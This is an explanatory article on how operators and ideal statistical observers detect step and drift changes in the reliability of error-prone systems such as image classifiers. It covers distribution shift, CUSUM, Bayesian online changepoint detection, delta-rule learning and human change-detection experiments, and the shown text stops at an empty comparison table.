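# Noticing gradual and abrupt change in systems that already make errors

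## What counts as a change in a system that already makes errors?

Many automated systems, such as spam filters, medical risk scores and programs that label objects in photographs, produce some wrong outputs in normal use, and the people who work with them know it. These are probabilistic systems, meaning that they are right on any given case only with some probability. A system's reliability is the share of cases it gets right, and its error rate is the share it gets wrong. Reliability can rise or fall over the life of a system, often without anyone telling the operator, the person who uses it. The operator then has to infer the change from a record that would have contained errors even if nothing had changed. Psychologists, statisticians and engineers have studied this inference under names such as change detection, learning in unstable environments and trust in automation.

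An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories, such as types of vehicle. If its reliability falls from 95% to 90%, its error rate doubles, from one picture in twenty to one in ten. Yet an operator would see no difference on most single pictures, because the classifier is usually right both before and after the fall.

### Why one error proves nothing

Suppose the operator sees one wrong label. An error is twice as likely at 90% reliability as at 95%, so seeing one should double the odds that the classifier has got worse. If those odds were 1 to 99, they are now 2 to 99, which is still only about a 2% chance. A correct label is weak evidence against a fall, since it is about 0.95 times as likely after the fall as before it. It takes about thirteen correct labels to cancel one error. Even an observer who used all this evidence perfectly would need many cases before reporting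 a fall.

*Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty* (Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts, 2011) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that the operator must keep apart. *Risk* is the uncertainty that remains even when a person knows the probabilities exactly. *Unexpected uncertainty* is the chance that the probabilities themselves have suddenly changed. The operator should learn nothing from an error that is only risk, but should start learning again if the error comes from a change.

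In one experiment, people chose among six locations on a board about 500 times. Each location produced a gain, a loss or nothing, with unknown probabilities that occasionally jumped. In two versions of the game, the instructions didn't mention the jumps. Forty-three people played the first version and 32 of them also played the second, but only a few realised afterwards that anything had been unstable. One participant, who had a run of bad outcomes at a favourite location, explained, "I tried to be rational and stay since it was the good one." When the instructions did mention jumps, participants generally detected them. The 30 people who played that version also came from the original 43, so practice could have helped, but an earlier experiment with the same full instructions and different participants had produced the same result.

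### Abrupt or gradual, announced or silent

How fast a system's reliability changes can vary independently of whether anyone tells the operator. People often conflate the two because new software tends to arrive suddenly and with notes, while wear and ageing tend to be slow and unannounced.

A step change moves the error rate from one level to another between two consecutive cases. Drift moves it gradually over many cases. The change point is the case at which the step happens or the drift begins. The machine-learning literature uses "concept drift" more loosely, for almost any change in the data over time. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), for instance, counts a sudden equipment failure as "sudden drift". Using "drift" only for slow change avoids this confusion.

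Slow change can happen in two ways. In what *CaDrift* (2026) calls gradual drift, an old and a new pattern coexist until the new one takes over; in incremental drift, everything shifts slightly at every step. Suppose the vehicle classifier is right on 95% of pictures without snow and 85% of pictures with it. As the share of snowy pictures rises from zero to half, overall reliability falls from 95% to 90%, even though reliability on each kind of picture is unchanged. A lens that slowly fogs could cause the same decline by making every picture a little worse. An operator who saw only a list of right and wrong labels could not tell which had happened. The start is the hardest part to see because, as *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) points out, the first few cases from a new source are easy to mistake for random noise.

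Whether a change is a step or a drift also depends on the timescale. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) defines gradual change by a maximum permitted difference over a chosen period. A fall from 95% to 90% over 200 pictures is a drift to an operator who looks at each picture, but a step to a supervisor who reads monthly totals.

A change is announced if someone tells the operator about it, and silent if nobody does. For the vehicle classifier the combinations might look like this:

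| | Announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Step change** | The developer installs a new version and sends notes listing the vehicles it now confuses | The developer installs the same version overnight and tells nobody |
| **Drift** | The developer warns that reliability will sink as autumn turns to winter | Dust builds up on the lens over several months and nobody checks |

Commercial language models may be a case of the silent release, because a company can replace the model behind an unchanged name. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a test in which researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 radiology examination questions and repeated them several months later. The model chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. This suggests that the model changed but doesn't prove it, because a language model's answers can vary between runs of the same version, and the different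 answers weren't necessarily worse.

A developer can forecast a seasonal decline in reliability. In *Beyond Clear Skies*, a paper on cameras that look for drones over cities, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) note that season and weather alter both the look of a scene and the contrast between target and background, and that detectors can do much worse in conditions their training did not cover. A developer who knows that the training pictures all date from summer can therefore warn operators in September, but cannot predict the day on which reliability will start to slip. The decline may also reverse in spring, which is why *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) uses the seasons as its example of recurring change.

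Drift can go unnoticed. Guan and colleagues cite a study of programs that predict deaths in hospital, which used 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland. The programs remained useful for more than a year, but their performance gradually declined. Such a decline sets off no alarm and produces no error message, as Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) say of drift in general in *TRACE*.

Another option, between announcing a change and saying nothing, is to warn people that changes can happen without saying when. The better-informed players in the board game got only this general warning, with no notice of any particular jump.

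### How a classifier gets worse when nobody touches it

An image classifier's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. If the developer freezes the weights, the same picture gets the same label in March and in November. Reliability can still fall, because it also depends on which pictures the classifier is given.

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) measured how often models get worse over time. They trained four standard kinds of model on a year of data at a time, then tested them on later data without updating them. Across 32 datasets from hospitals, airlines, weather records and stock markets, performance degraded in 91% of the 128 pairings of model and dataset. The researchers had picked data without abrupt changes, but some models still held steady for a long time and then failed quite suddenly. On one dataset, a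 neural network began to degrade after performing well for a year, while a simple linear model stayed accurate. So a gradual change in the world can produce a nearly sudden jump in error. These models predicted quantities such as temperatures and delays, not categories, and the 91% figure is the share of pairings that got worse, not the size of the decline.

What can change around a frozen classifier? Write *X* for the picture and *Y* for the correct label. Guan and colleagues separate three cases.

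In covariate shift, the distribution of pictures, *P*(*X*), changes, but the probability of each label given a picture, *P*(*Y*|*X*), does not. For example, snow makes a truck harder to recognise, but the correct label is still "truck".

In label shift, the mix of categories, *P*(*Y*), changes while each category looks the same as before. Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of trucks and 80% of tanks. If one vehicle in six is a tank, its overall reliability is 95%. If that share rises to four in nine, overall reliability falls to 90%, even though the classifier is as reliable on each category as before.

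In concept shift, the correct label for the same picture changes, so *P*(*Y*|*X*) changes. Guan and colleagues give the medical example of a new clinical guideline that leads to a different diagnosis from the same patient data. A classifier that separates military from civilian vehicles would face concept shift if an army started using a civilian model of pickup. Labelling that pickup civilian would often be wrong, though it was right a month earlier, and nothing in the picture would show why.

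When the developer releases a new version, the weights have changed and the same picture may get a different label. Running a stored set of pictures through the classifier again can reveal such a change without knowledge of the right answers, provided the program always gives the same output for the same input. If the labels differ from last month's, the program has changed. If they are identical while errors in the field have gone up, the cause lies in the pictures or in what they indicate. Guan and colleagues describe "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model trained on new cases loses some of its skill on old ones. A new version can also keep the same overall reliability while making its errors on different pictures.

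Project Maven, the US military's programme for recognising objects in drone and satellite imagery, has had both changed inputs and new versions. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about it, told The Wire China that algorithms which worked acceptably in deserts fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. In Ukraine they failed on snow and on tanks that had lost their turrets. Scores recovered after the contractors retrained the algorithms on new imagery. This took time overall, though *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) also describes staff phoning Microsoft and Amazon to get algorithms retrained overnight. This is a journalist's account and doesn't explain how the percentages were measured. Any attentive operator would notice collapses this large, but a fall from 95% to 90% can have the same causes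 and is much harder to notice.

### Errors by the classifier and errors by the operator

A classifier that decides whether a picture shows a tank can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a "tank" label on something else, and a false negative is a tank that the classifier fails to label as one. Reliability counts both kinds together, so it can hide which kind has increased. Suppose that 100 pictures in 1,000 show tanks, and that at 95% reliability the 50 errors split evenly between the two kinds. If reliability falls to 90% entirely because of extra false negatives, the classifier misses 75 of the 100 tanks instead of 25. If it falls entirely because of extra false positives, the classifier still misses 25 tanks, but it now labels 75 other vehicles as tanks. An operator who checks only the pictures labelled "tank" would see the extra false positives but not the missed tanks.

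The operator's own mistakes are about whether the error rate has changed, not about any one picture. The operator can fail to report a real change (a missed change) or report one that did not happen (a false report). Chance alone can produce clusters of errors that lead to false reports. A classifier that stays at 95% accuracy makes three or more errors in about 1% of blocks of ten pictures, so an operator who works through 1,000 pictures in such blocks should expect about one block to look alarming. Reporting every such cluster would catch more real changes but also produce more false reports.

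### Noticing, adapting and knowing what changed

An operator might start double-checking truck labels over a week and still say, if asked, that the classifier hadn't changed. That operator has adapted to the change without noticing it. Experiments that record only behaviour cannot show whether an operator who adapted also noticed the change.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalyses a chess study in which players received computer advice that was correct 80% of the time for twenty trials and 20% of the time for the last ten. Players ended up with a good move on about 70% of trials just before the change, 21% in the first five trials after it, and 33% in the last five, so they recovered about a quarter of what they had lost. The moves they chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable fall, which means the damage came through the advice. The analysis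 measures this partial recovery but does not establish how many players believed that the advice had changed, because a player can become warier after a few bad moves without believing that. The study also tested only a large drop in accuracy, twelve times the size of a drop from 95% to 90%.

People can adapt to a change without being able to say what changed. In *Adaptive forgetting speed in working memory*, de Jong, Wilhelm and Akyürek (2024) had people remember colours for a few seconds at a time. Halfway through one experiment, they changed how soon a colour was likely to become irrelevant, without telling the participants. Those for whom colours now became irrelevant sooner began to forget them faster, which suited the new conditions, but those who faced the opposite switch did not slow their forgetting. Afterwards, 57% of all participants said they had noticed no change, and none of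 the others could say what it was. Because the questions came only at the end, some participants may have noticed something briefly and then forgotten it.

Movement experiments also vary the speed of the change. In *Intermanual transfer of visuomotor adaptation is related to awareness*, Werner, Strüder and Donchin (2019) had 48 people reach for targets while a screen showed their hand movements rotated by 30 or 75 degrees, either all at once or in steps of 3 degrees. They measured awareness by asking people to switch their correction off, reasoning that people can control what they know about. All four groups adapted, but awareness was clearly greater in the group that met 75 degrees at once. A sudden 30-degree rotation did not have that effect, so abruptness alone was not enough. The comparison at 75 degrees is imperfect because the gradual group reached the full rotation only at the end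 of training and had corrected for about 51 degrees of it, against 70 in the sudden group.

Noticing a change seems to go with better choices. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* used a questionnaire to sort participants by whether they were aware that the probabilities in a gambling task had changed. Those who were aware chose the better option more often and, on average, placed the change within about ten trials of where it happened. Awareness may have improved their choices, or close attention to the outcomes may have led to both the awareness and the better choices.

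Identifying what changed is harder still. Zuniga and colleagues inserted faults into records of simulated household tasks and trained programs to trace them. The programs scored about 0.85, where 1 is perfect, at naming who or what was responsible, but only about 0.49 at naming the mechanism, though there were also more mechanisms to choose from. An operator of the vehicle classifier can usefully report "more errors since Tuesday" without knowing the mechanism. But somebody has to find it before choosing a remedy, because the developer can withdraw a bad version, while errors caused by snow require new training pictures or more checking by hand.

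## How many cases would a perfect observer need?

Even the most skilled operator has to wait for enough errors to accumulate before reporting "more errors since Tuesday." An ideal observer, meaning a calculation that uses all the evidence as well as probability theory allows, shows how short that wait could be. The usual measure of the wait is detection delay, the number of cases between the change point and the report.

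Manufacturers faced this problem long before software developers did. Walter Shewhart's charts for monitoring manufacturing quality became influential in the 1920s and 1930s, and in 1954 E. S. Page proposed the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. It needs only a running total, so a person could do it with pencil and paper.

### Scoring a single case

Suppose the vehicle classifier's error rate is either still 5% or has risen to 10%. Each case gets a score based on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the outcome at a 10% error rate divided by its probability at 5%. The ratio is 2 for an error, as in the earlier example of a single wrong label, and about 0.947 for a correct label.

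An observer could combine several cases by multiplying their ratios, but adding the logarithms of the ratios is easier. An error scores +0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, and a correct label scores −0.054, the natural logarithm of 0.947.

While the classifier is still 95% accurate, the average score per case is 0.05 × 0.693 − 0.95 × 0.054, or about −0.017. At 90% it is 0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.054, or about +0.021. The total therefore tends to fall before the change and rise after it. The rise is slow compared with the effect of a single error, which adds 0.693, more than thirty times the average gain per case.

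### The running sum

A plain total would work badly. After 1,000 cases at 95% reliability it would stand at about −17, and a classifier that then fell to 90% would need another 800 cases just to bring it back to zero. Page's remedy was to stop the total from going below zero. If *z* is the score of the latest case, then

new sum = max(0, old sum + *z*).

The test raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold chosen in advance. Resetting at zero also means that nobody has to know when the change happened. The sum always equals the evidence for a change at the past case where a change looks most likely, so the test in effect checks every possible change point at once.

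Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% takes too many cases to follow by hand, so this example uses a larger fall, from 90% to 50%. An error now scores ln(0.5/0.1) = +1.61 and a correct label scores ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59. The threshold is ln(1,000) = 6.91.

| Case | Outcome | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0 |
| 2 | Correct | 0 |
| 3 | Error | 1.61 |
| 4 | Correct | 1.02 |
| 5 | Correct | 0.43 |
| 6 | Correct | 0 |
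| 7 | Error | 1.61 |
| 8 | Error | 3.22 |
| 9 | Correct | 2.63 |
| 10 | Error | 4.24 |
| 11 | Error | 5.85 |
| 12 | Error | 7.46 (alarm) |

The three correct labels after the error at case 3 bring the sum back to zero. The errors from case 7 onwards come too close together for the correct label at case 9 to cancel them. The sum was last at zero after case 6, so the best estimate of the change point is case 7.

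This version tests only for deterioration. Hospitals use the same score to monitor surgeons, and *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes a two-sided form in which a second sum, with the signs reversed, tests for improvement.

### Delay against false alarms

A higher threshold makes the test more cautious. It produces fewer false alarms, which are the equivalent of an operator's false reports, but the test takes longer to detect a change.

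The threshold is set at the logarithm of 1,000 because of an argument that Gary Lorden published in 1971, which *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) explains. If nothing has changed, and someone starts a total at one particular case and never resets it, the chance that it ever reaches ln 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. CUSUM is equivalent to starting such a total at every case and stopping as soon as any of them reaches ln 1,000. Lorden proved that the average wait for a false alarm is then at least 1,000 cases.

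The delay follows from how fast the sum climbs after the change. Its average gain per case is the information per case, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For outcomes that are either right or wrong, with error rate *p*₀ before the change and *p*₁ after it, *Quickest Change Point Detection with Measurements over a Lossy Link* (2025) gives the formula

*I* = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*₁) ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)).

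A sum that gains *I* per case needs about ln(1,000)/*I* cases to reach ln(1,000). In general:

delay ≈ ln(average cases between false alarms) / information per case.

For one false alarm per 1,000 cases, this first-order rule gives the following delays.

| Fall in reliability | Information per case | Delay by the first-order rule |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 90% | 0.0207 | 334 cases |
| 90% to 80% | 0.0444 | 156 cases |
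| 90% to 50% | 0.511 | 14 cases |

A fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% doubles the error rate, as does a fall from 90% to 80%. The second fall takes less than half as long to detect, because errors provide most of the evidence and they occur twice as often. A very reliable system is hard to monitor because it rarely makes the errors that would reveal a change.

Because the rule contains a logarithm, the delay grows fairly slowly as false alarms become rarer. Making them ten times rarer adds about 111 cases for the fall from 95% to 90%, and between four and five for the fall from 90% to 50%.

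Lorden showed that, as false alarms become very rare, no test with the same limit on them can shorten this delay by any meaningful fraction. He judged tests by their worst case, in which the change comes at the least convenient moment and after the least helpful run of outcomes. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's standard for any limit on false alarms, provided the threshold is set to match that limit. In 1998 Tze Leung Lai extended Lorden's lower bound on the delay to cases that are not independent of one another. Other standards favour other tests. Moshe Pollak proposed a less pessimistic standard in 1985, and Bartroff and Tartakovsky mention a comparison in which a rival procedure, Shiryaev–Roberts, beat CUSUM when the change came late.

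### How much the rule overstates the delay

The first-order rule is accurate when false alarms are extremely rare. At one false alarm per 1,000 cases, it overestimates the delay, most of all for small changes. In *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012) simulated 20,000 sequences of right and wrong outcomes for each of many changes in the error rate. They set CUSUM to give a false alarm about every 500 to 600 cases. CUSUM took 44 cases on average to detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20%, compared with about 140 by the rule. A rise from 10% to 50% took 8 cases, compared with about 12 by the rule.

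There are two reasons for the gap. First, a threshold of ln 1,000 guarantees at least 1,000 cases between false alarms, but in practice it gives far more. Second, *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) cites a more exact formula, which subtracts a constant from the logarithm before dividing. The constant hardly matters when the logarithm is large, but it matters here because the logarithm is only 6.9.

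With whole-number scores, we can directly calculate how quickly a test detects a fall in reliability from 95% to 90%. The test adds 13 points for each error, subtracts 1 for each correct label, never lets the score go below zero, and raises an alarm when the score reaches 53. If reliability stays at 95%, the test gives a false alarm every 998 cases on average. If reliability has fallen to 90%, it takes an average of 101 cases to raise the alarm, starting from a score of zero.

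So a perfect observer who really accepted one false alarm per 1,000 cases would need about 100 cases, not 334. The figure of 334 is for a much more cautious observer, whose threshold of 6.9 would produce one false alarm in tens of thousands of cases. The fairer benchmark for a person depends on how much trouble a false report causes. An operator who can ask a colleague for a quick check can use the looser test, but one whose report would take the classifier out of service probably needs the stricter one.

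Even 100 cases is a long wait for an answer to such a simple question. At 90% reliability, the operator would see about ten errors in those cases, compared with five if nothing had changed.

### When the error rate creeps up

The calculations so far assume a step change. When the error rate drifts gradually, the early cases provide almost no evidence of the change because the rate has hardly moved. Suppose it rises steadily from 5% to 10% over 1,000 cases. After 100 cases it is 5.5%, and each case provides about one eightieth as much information as a case at 10%.

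Liang and colleagues extended the theory to changes that develop over time. They add up the information from each case after the change point, and the delay is roughly the number of cases needed for the total to reach the logarithm of the average interval between false alarms. Like the rule for steps, this holds in the limit of very rare false alarms, so applying it at 1,000 cases is an approximation. It also assumes the observer knows the shape and speed of the drift, but not when it began.

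The table below applies the extended rule to the vehicle classifier. It also counts the extra errors, meaning those beyond what a classifier still at 95% would have made by the time of the alarm.

| Rise in error rate from 5% to 10% | Delay | Error rate at the alarm | Extra errors before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 334 cases | 10% | 17 |
| Drift over 1,000 cases | about 980 cases | 9.9% | 24 |
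| Drift over 10,000 cases | about 4,400 cases | 7.2% | 49 |

The slowest change takes thirteen times as long to detect as the step but causes only about three times as many extra errors. The delay grows more than the harm because harm is proportional to the rise in the error rate, while evidence grows roughly with the square of that rise. A rise of half a percentage point does a tenth of the harm of a five-point rise and provides about an eightieth of the evidence. If a steady drift is still under way when the alarm is raised, making it ten times slower multiplies the delay by about 4.6 and the extra errors by about 2.2.

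Whether that is reassuring depends on how much harm each error does. If every error does the same modest harm, an operator who takes 4,400 cases to notice a slow drift suffers less total harm than one would expect from the delay. If a single missed tank could be disastrous, 49 extra errors are still worse than 17. An operator who never notices the drift ends up with a 10% error rate, however slowly it arrived.

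All three delays use the cautious threshold of 6.9, so they are comparable with one another but not with the 101 cases of the looser test. If the test were actually allowed one false alarm per 1,000 cases, the benchmark would be almost meaningless for very slow drift, because an alarm that went off at random once every 1,000 cases would satisfy that limit. On average, it would go off 1,000 cases into the slowest drift, when the error rate was only 5.5%, without using any evidence.

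Drift also makes the calculation harder. In a step change every error has the same score, but in a drift the score depends on how long ago the drift is assumed to have begun, because an error just after the start is barely more likely than before. The observer therefore can't keep just a single running sum and has to go back over past cases for each possible starting point. Liang and colleagues give an example with three measurements in which the third moves the best estimate of the change point backwards, which never happens in the ordinary test. They keep the work manageable by looking back over only a window of recent cases.

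A change that fades is even harder to detect. If the information per case shrinks quickly enough after the change point, evidence accumulates too slowly for even the best test to perform well. A classifier that gets slightly worse in autumn and recovers in spring could return to normal before an ideal observer had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

### Taking account of how often changes happen

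CUSUM's user sets the threshold by deciding how many false alarms are tolerable, without estimating how common changes are. A Bayesian observer starts with an assumed change frequency, which is the probability per case that a change point occurs, and updates the probability of a change after every outcome.

The best-known method of this kind comes from Adams and MacKay's *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007). According to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013), Paul Fearnhead and Zhen Liu developed it independently. The method tracks the run length, the number of cases since the last change point. Because the true run length is unknown, the method keeps a probability for every possible value.

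When a new outcome arrives, the calculation goes through four steps.

1. For each possible run length, it works out how likely the new outcome was, using only the cases since that supposed change point.
2. It multiplies the probability of each run length by that likelihood, and by the probability that no change has just occurred. Each of these runs is now one case longer.
3. It multiplies the same terms by the change frequency instead and adds them together. The total goes to a run length of zero, meaning that a new run is starting.
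4. It rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one.

Suppose the classifier made 10 errors in the last 200 cases, and 3 of them were in the last 10. If the last change was 200 cases ago, the chance of an error on the next case is about 5%. If it was 10 cases ago, the chance is about 33%, assuming at the start that every error rate was equally likely after the change. Another error would multiply the odds of the short run relative to the long one by about six. A correct label would slightly favour the long run.

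The result is a set of probabilities. It can support statements such as "there is an 80% chance that something changed in the last 50 cases", and averaging over all the run lengths gives a prediction for the next outcome. Someone still has to decide how high the probability of a change must be before reporting one.

Adams and MacKay tried the method on measurements from drilling a well, on daily stock-market returns from 1972 to 1975, and on a century of British coal-mining disasters. In the well data, the drops in estimated run length matched the visible jumps between layers of rock. They chose beforehand how often to expect changes in each dataset: one per 250 measurements for the well, one per 250 trading days for the stock market, and one per 1,000 weeks for the mines.

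That choice can matter a great deal. In the simpler problem, where reliability is either 90% or 50%, suppose an observer is certain that it was 90% a moment ago and then sees three errors in a row. An observer who assumes one change per 100 cases should put the probability of a fall at 61%. One who assumes one change per 10,000 cases should put it at 1.5%, and would need six errors in a row to go above one half.

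Someone who seems slow to notice a change may be reasoning well from the belief that changes are rare, which complicates any comparison between people and an ideal observer. Norton, Acerbi and colleagues (2019), in *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability*, built this possibility into their models. Their participants sorted ellipses into two categories whose proportions jumped every 80 to 120 trials, without being told how often the jumps would come. The researchers adapted Adams and MacKay's method to calculate what an ideal observer who knew that schedule would do. They also built versions that reasoned in the same way from wrong beliefs, either about how long the proportions stayed constant or about which values they could take. An experimenter who compared people only with the fully informed version could mistake a wrong belief for poor reasoning.

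Adams and MacKay's method assumes that the error rate is constant between change points and that its value after a change does not depend on its value before. Drift breaks both assumptions. The method can only approximate a slow rise from 5% to 10% as a series of small steps, none of which stands out clearly.

### What the benchmarks assume

The version of CUSUM in the tables assumes that the observer knows the error rates before and after the change. An operator rarely knows either, and even the starting rate takes many cases to learn. A classifier that is 95% reliable has about a one in ten chance of making five or more errors in its first 50 cases, which would make it look 90% reliable or worse.

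Ross and colleagues measured how much not knowing the error rates before and after a change delays detection. Their test requires neither rate and compares the proportion of errors before and after each possible change point. When the error rate rose from 10% to 20% after 300 cases, the test took about 56 cases to detect the change, compared with 44 for a CUSUM given both rates. When the same rise came after only 50 cases, it took about 163. To come close to the ideal, an observer therefore needs a long record of normal performance, which someone who has just started using a system lacks.

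Wrong knowledge of the error rates can be worse than none. The same researchers set up a CUSUM to detect a rise from 20% to 30% and gave it sequences in which the rate rose from 10% to 20%. It took 497 cases on average to raise an alarm. The test was set to treat 20% as normal, so after the rise it raised alarms about as often as it would raise false ones. An operator who underestimates how good a system used to be could make the same mistake. The added delay was much smaller for a large change, with a rise from 10% to 50% taking about 17 cases to detect instead of 8.

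These calculations also assume that the cases are independent, meaning that one error doesn't make the next more likely unless reliability has changed. Pictures from a moving camera often break this assumption. If the classifier mislabels a truck in one frame, it will probably mislabel the same truck in the next. Five such frames in a row would score 65 points in the whole-number test and set off its alarm at 53, although they amount to little more than one error. Counting each vehicle once would work better than counting frames.

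Finally, the observer has to learn whether the system was right on every case. In some settings the answer is recorded routinely, as when a hospital records whether a patient survived an operation. In others, someone has to produce it. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) consider AI programs that write medical notes and AI judges that grade them. They propose using CUSUM to track how often clinicians disagree with the judge, which requires clinicians to check a sample of the notes themselves. An alarm would not identify the cause, because disagreement can rise when the judge, the note-writing program or the mix of patients changes. The delays in this section count only cases with a known answer, so an operator who seldom learns the answer will go through many more cases before detecting a change.

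## How do people detect an abrupt change in a probability?

Psychologists have tried to work out how people detect a change in a probability without keeping running sums of logarithms in their heads. They usually show someone a long series of two-way outcomes, such as red and blue, change the underlying probability without notice, and ask for an estimate of it after every outcome. Participants therefore have the same complete feedback as the ideal observer.

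### Lights, rings and a button for second thoughts

Robinson ran an early experiment of this kind in 1964. Participants watched flashing lights and continually estimated a probability that changed in steps. The instructions explained in detail that a probability can vary over time, so participants knew to expect changes.

*The Perception of Probability* (Gallistel et al., 2014) describes the best-known experiment on this question. Ten people each watched 10,000 draws from an on-screen box of red and green rings, in sessions of 1,000. After each draw, they could drag a slider to show what percentage of the rings they thought were green, or leave it alone and click "Next". They knew from the instructions that a different box might replace the current one without any signal. They could also click buttons labelled "I think the box has changed" and "I take that back".

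The buttons measure noticing separately from adapting. Participants used the slider to give their estimate, the first button to report a change, and the second to mark an earlier report as false. They reported large changes quickly, and sometimes withdrew a report after seeing more draws. Over the sessions, the frequency of their reports moved towards the true frequency of changes, so they seem to have been learning how often to expect a change.

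Quick reports of large changes are less impressive than they sound, because large changes take few observations to detect. Under the first-order rule, an ideal observer needs about 20 draws to detect that a box has gone from 30% to 70% green, compared with 334 cases to detect that a classifier has fallen from 95% to 90% reliability.

However, the sliders stayed still for many draws and then jumped, which is hard to reconcile with the most common theory of how people learn.

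### Learning at a fixed rate

That theory is the delta rule. After every outcome, the observer shifts the estimate by a fixed fraction of the prediction error, which is the difference between what happened and what the observer expected:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate).

The fraction α is the learning rate. For the vehicle classifier, let the estimate be its error rate, and count an error as 1 and a correct label as 0. Suppose the estimate is 10% and α is 0.2. An error gives a prediction error of 0.9, so the estimate rises by 0.18 to 28%. A correct label gives a prediction error of −0.1, so the estimate falls by 0.02 to 8%. The observer has to remember only one number. Researchers have since fitted the same formula to people's judgements of an automated aid, in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*

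In the CUSUM example, reliability falls from 90% to 50% at case 7 of 12. An observer who starts with an estimated error rate of 10% and uses a learning rate of 0.05 ends at 31%, well short of the true 50%. With a learning rate of 0.2, the observer ends at 67%, and the estimate also jumps to 25% after a single error at case 3, before reliability has fallen.

No fixed learning rate lets a delta rule both adapt quickly after an abrupt change and keep its estimate steady despite noise. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* illustrates the slow adaptation with an imaginary share whose average price jumps from $10 to $20. A delta rule predicts the price well before the jump and badly just after it.

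The second problem is worse for small changes. If the classifier makes errors at a steady 5%, the estimate of an observer with a learning rate of 0.2 fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, which would hide a rise from 5% to 10%. A learning rate of 0.01 reduces the standard deviation to about 1.5 points, but the estimate then takes 69 cases to move halfway to a new error rate.

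### Learning faster after a surprise

An observer could do better by learning slowly while things are stable and quickly after a change. Foucault and Meyniel (2024), in *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities*, use a formula of this kind for one of their tasks:

learning rate = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *c*.

Here *c* is the probability that a change has just happened, given the latest outcome, and *u* measures how uncertain the observer already was about the old estimate. If a change is certain, *c* is 1, so the learning rate is 1 and the observer discards the old estimate. If a change is impossible, *c* is 0 and the learning rate is *u*.

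Holding *u* at 0.05 isolates the effect of surprise. This example assumes one change per 100 cases, after which any error rate is equally likely. When the first error occurs, at case 3, the estimated error rate is 9%. The probability of a change is then about 5%, and the learning rate rises from 0.05 to 0.10. At case 7, the first error after the real change, the learning rate is only 0.08. By case 12 it is 0.06, although five of the last six cases were errors. Each error raises the estimate, which makes the next error less surprising. A rule that responds only to the latest surprise therefore learns fastest from the error at case 3, which came before the real change.

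The solution is to let doubt build up over several cases. In the full calculation, *u* rises when recent outcomes fit the old estimate poorly, and a large *u* keeps the learning rate high even when the latest outcome is unsurprising.

Running a fast delta rule and a slow one side by side has a similar effect. The two learners, with rates of 0.2 and 0.05, start with equal weight. After each case, each learner's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to the outcome, and the weights are rescaled to sum to one. The overall estimate is the weighted average of the learners' estimates. In the twelve cases, the slow learner does better at first and has 65% of the weight by case 6. Once the errors begin, the fast learner predicts them better, and it has 87% of the weight by case 12. The combined estimate rises from 12% just before the change to 62% at the end.

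This is a simplified version of the method in *A Mixture of Delta-Rules* (2013), where each learner stands for a possible run length and its weight depends on how probable that run length is. The method approximates the Bayesian calculation while storing only a few numbers. The original article reported that a mixture with few learners described human behaviour best. However, in *Correction*, Wilson, Nassar and colleagues (2018) acknowledged a mistake that changed some of the results, so the original figures should be treated with caution.

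### Keeping an estimate until it breaks

Gallistel and colleagues proposed a different explanation for why the sliders in their experiment stayed still. In their model, people keep an estimate as long as it fits the evidence. They check the fit after each outcome and look for a better estimate only when the current one fails.

1. Compare the current estimate with the share of errors actually observed since the last change point.
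2. If the mismatch is below a threshold, do nothing.
3. If it is above the threshold, ask why. The probability may have changed, or the old estimate may have been poor because it rested on too few outcomes.
4. If a change is the better explanation, find the most likely change point and make a new estimate from the outcomes after it. Otherwise, correct the old estimate.
5. Check whether the last change point still looks necessary in the light of what has happened since. If it doesn't, delete it.

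The twelve-case example assumes that the 10% estimate comes from a long earlier record, so it is unlikely to be poor, and that the observer tests it against the cases from case 1 onwards. The mismatch is the number of cases multiplied by the information per case, which comes from the formula used for the ideal observer's delay, with the observed error rate in place of the new one. The example uses a threshold of 3.

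The single error at case 3 produces a mismatch of only 0.6, so the estimate doesn't change. The errors at cases 7 and 8 raise the mismatch to 2.1. The correct label at case 9 lowers it to 1.8, but the error at case 10 raises it to 3.1, and the estimate now counts as broken. The most likely change point is case 7. Three of the four cases from 7 to 10 were errors, so the estimate jumps from 10% to 75%. It stays at 75% because the next two errors fit it well.

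In the final step, the observer may have second thoughts about whether a change occurred. If the ten labels after case 10 had all been correct, there would have been three errors in the fourteen cases since the supposed change. The old estimate of 10% fits that record well enough, so the observer would delete the change point and, in the experiment, press "I take that back".

The table gives the estimated error rate after each case under every version.

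| Case | Outcome | Fixed rate 0.05 | Fixed rate 0.2 | Surprise only | Fast and slow combined | Keep until broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
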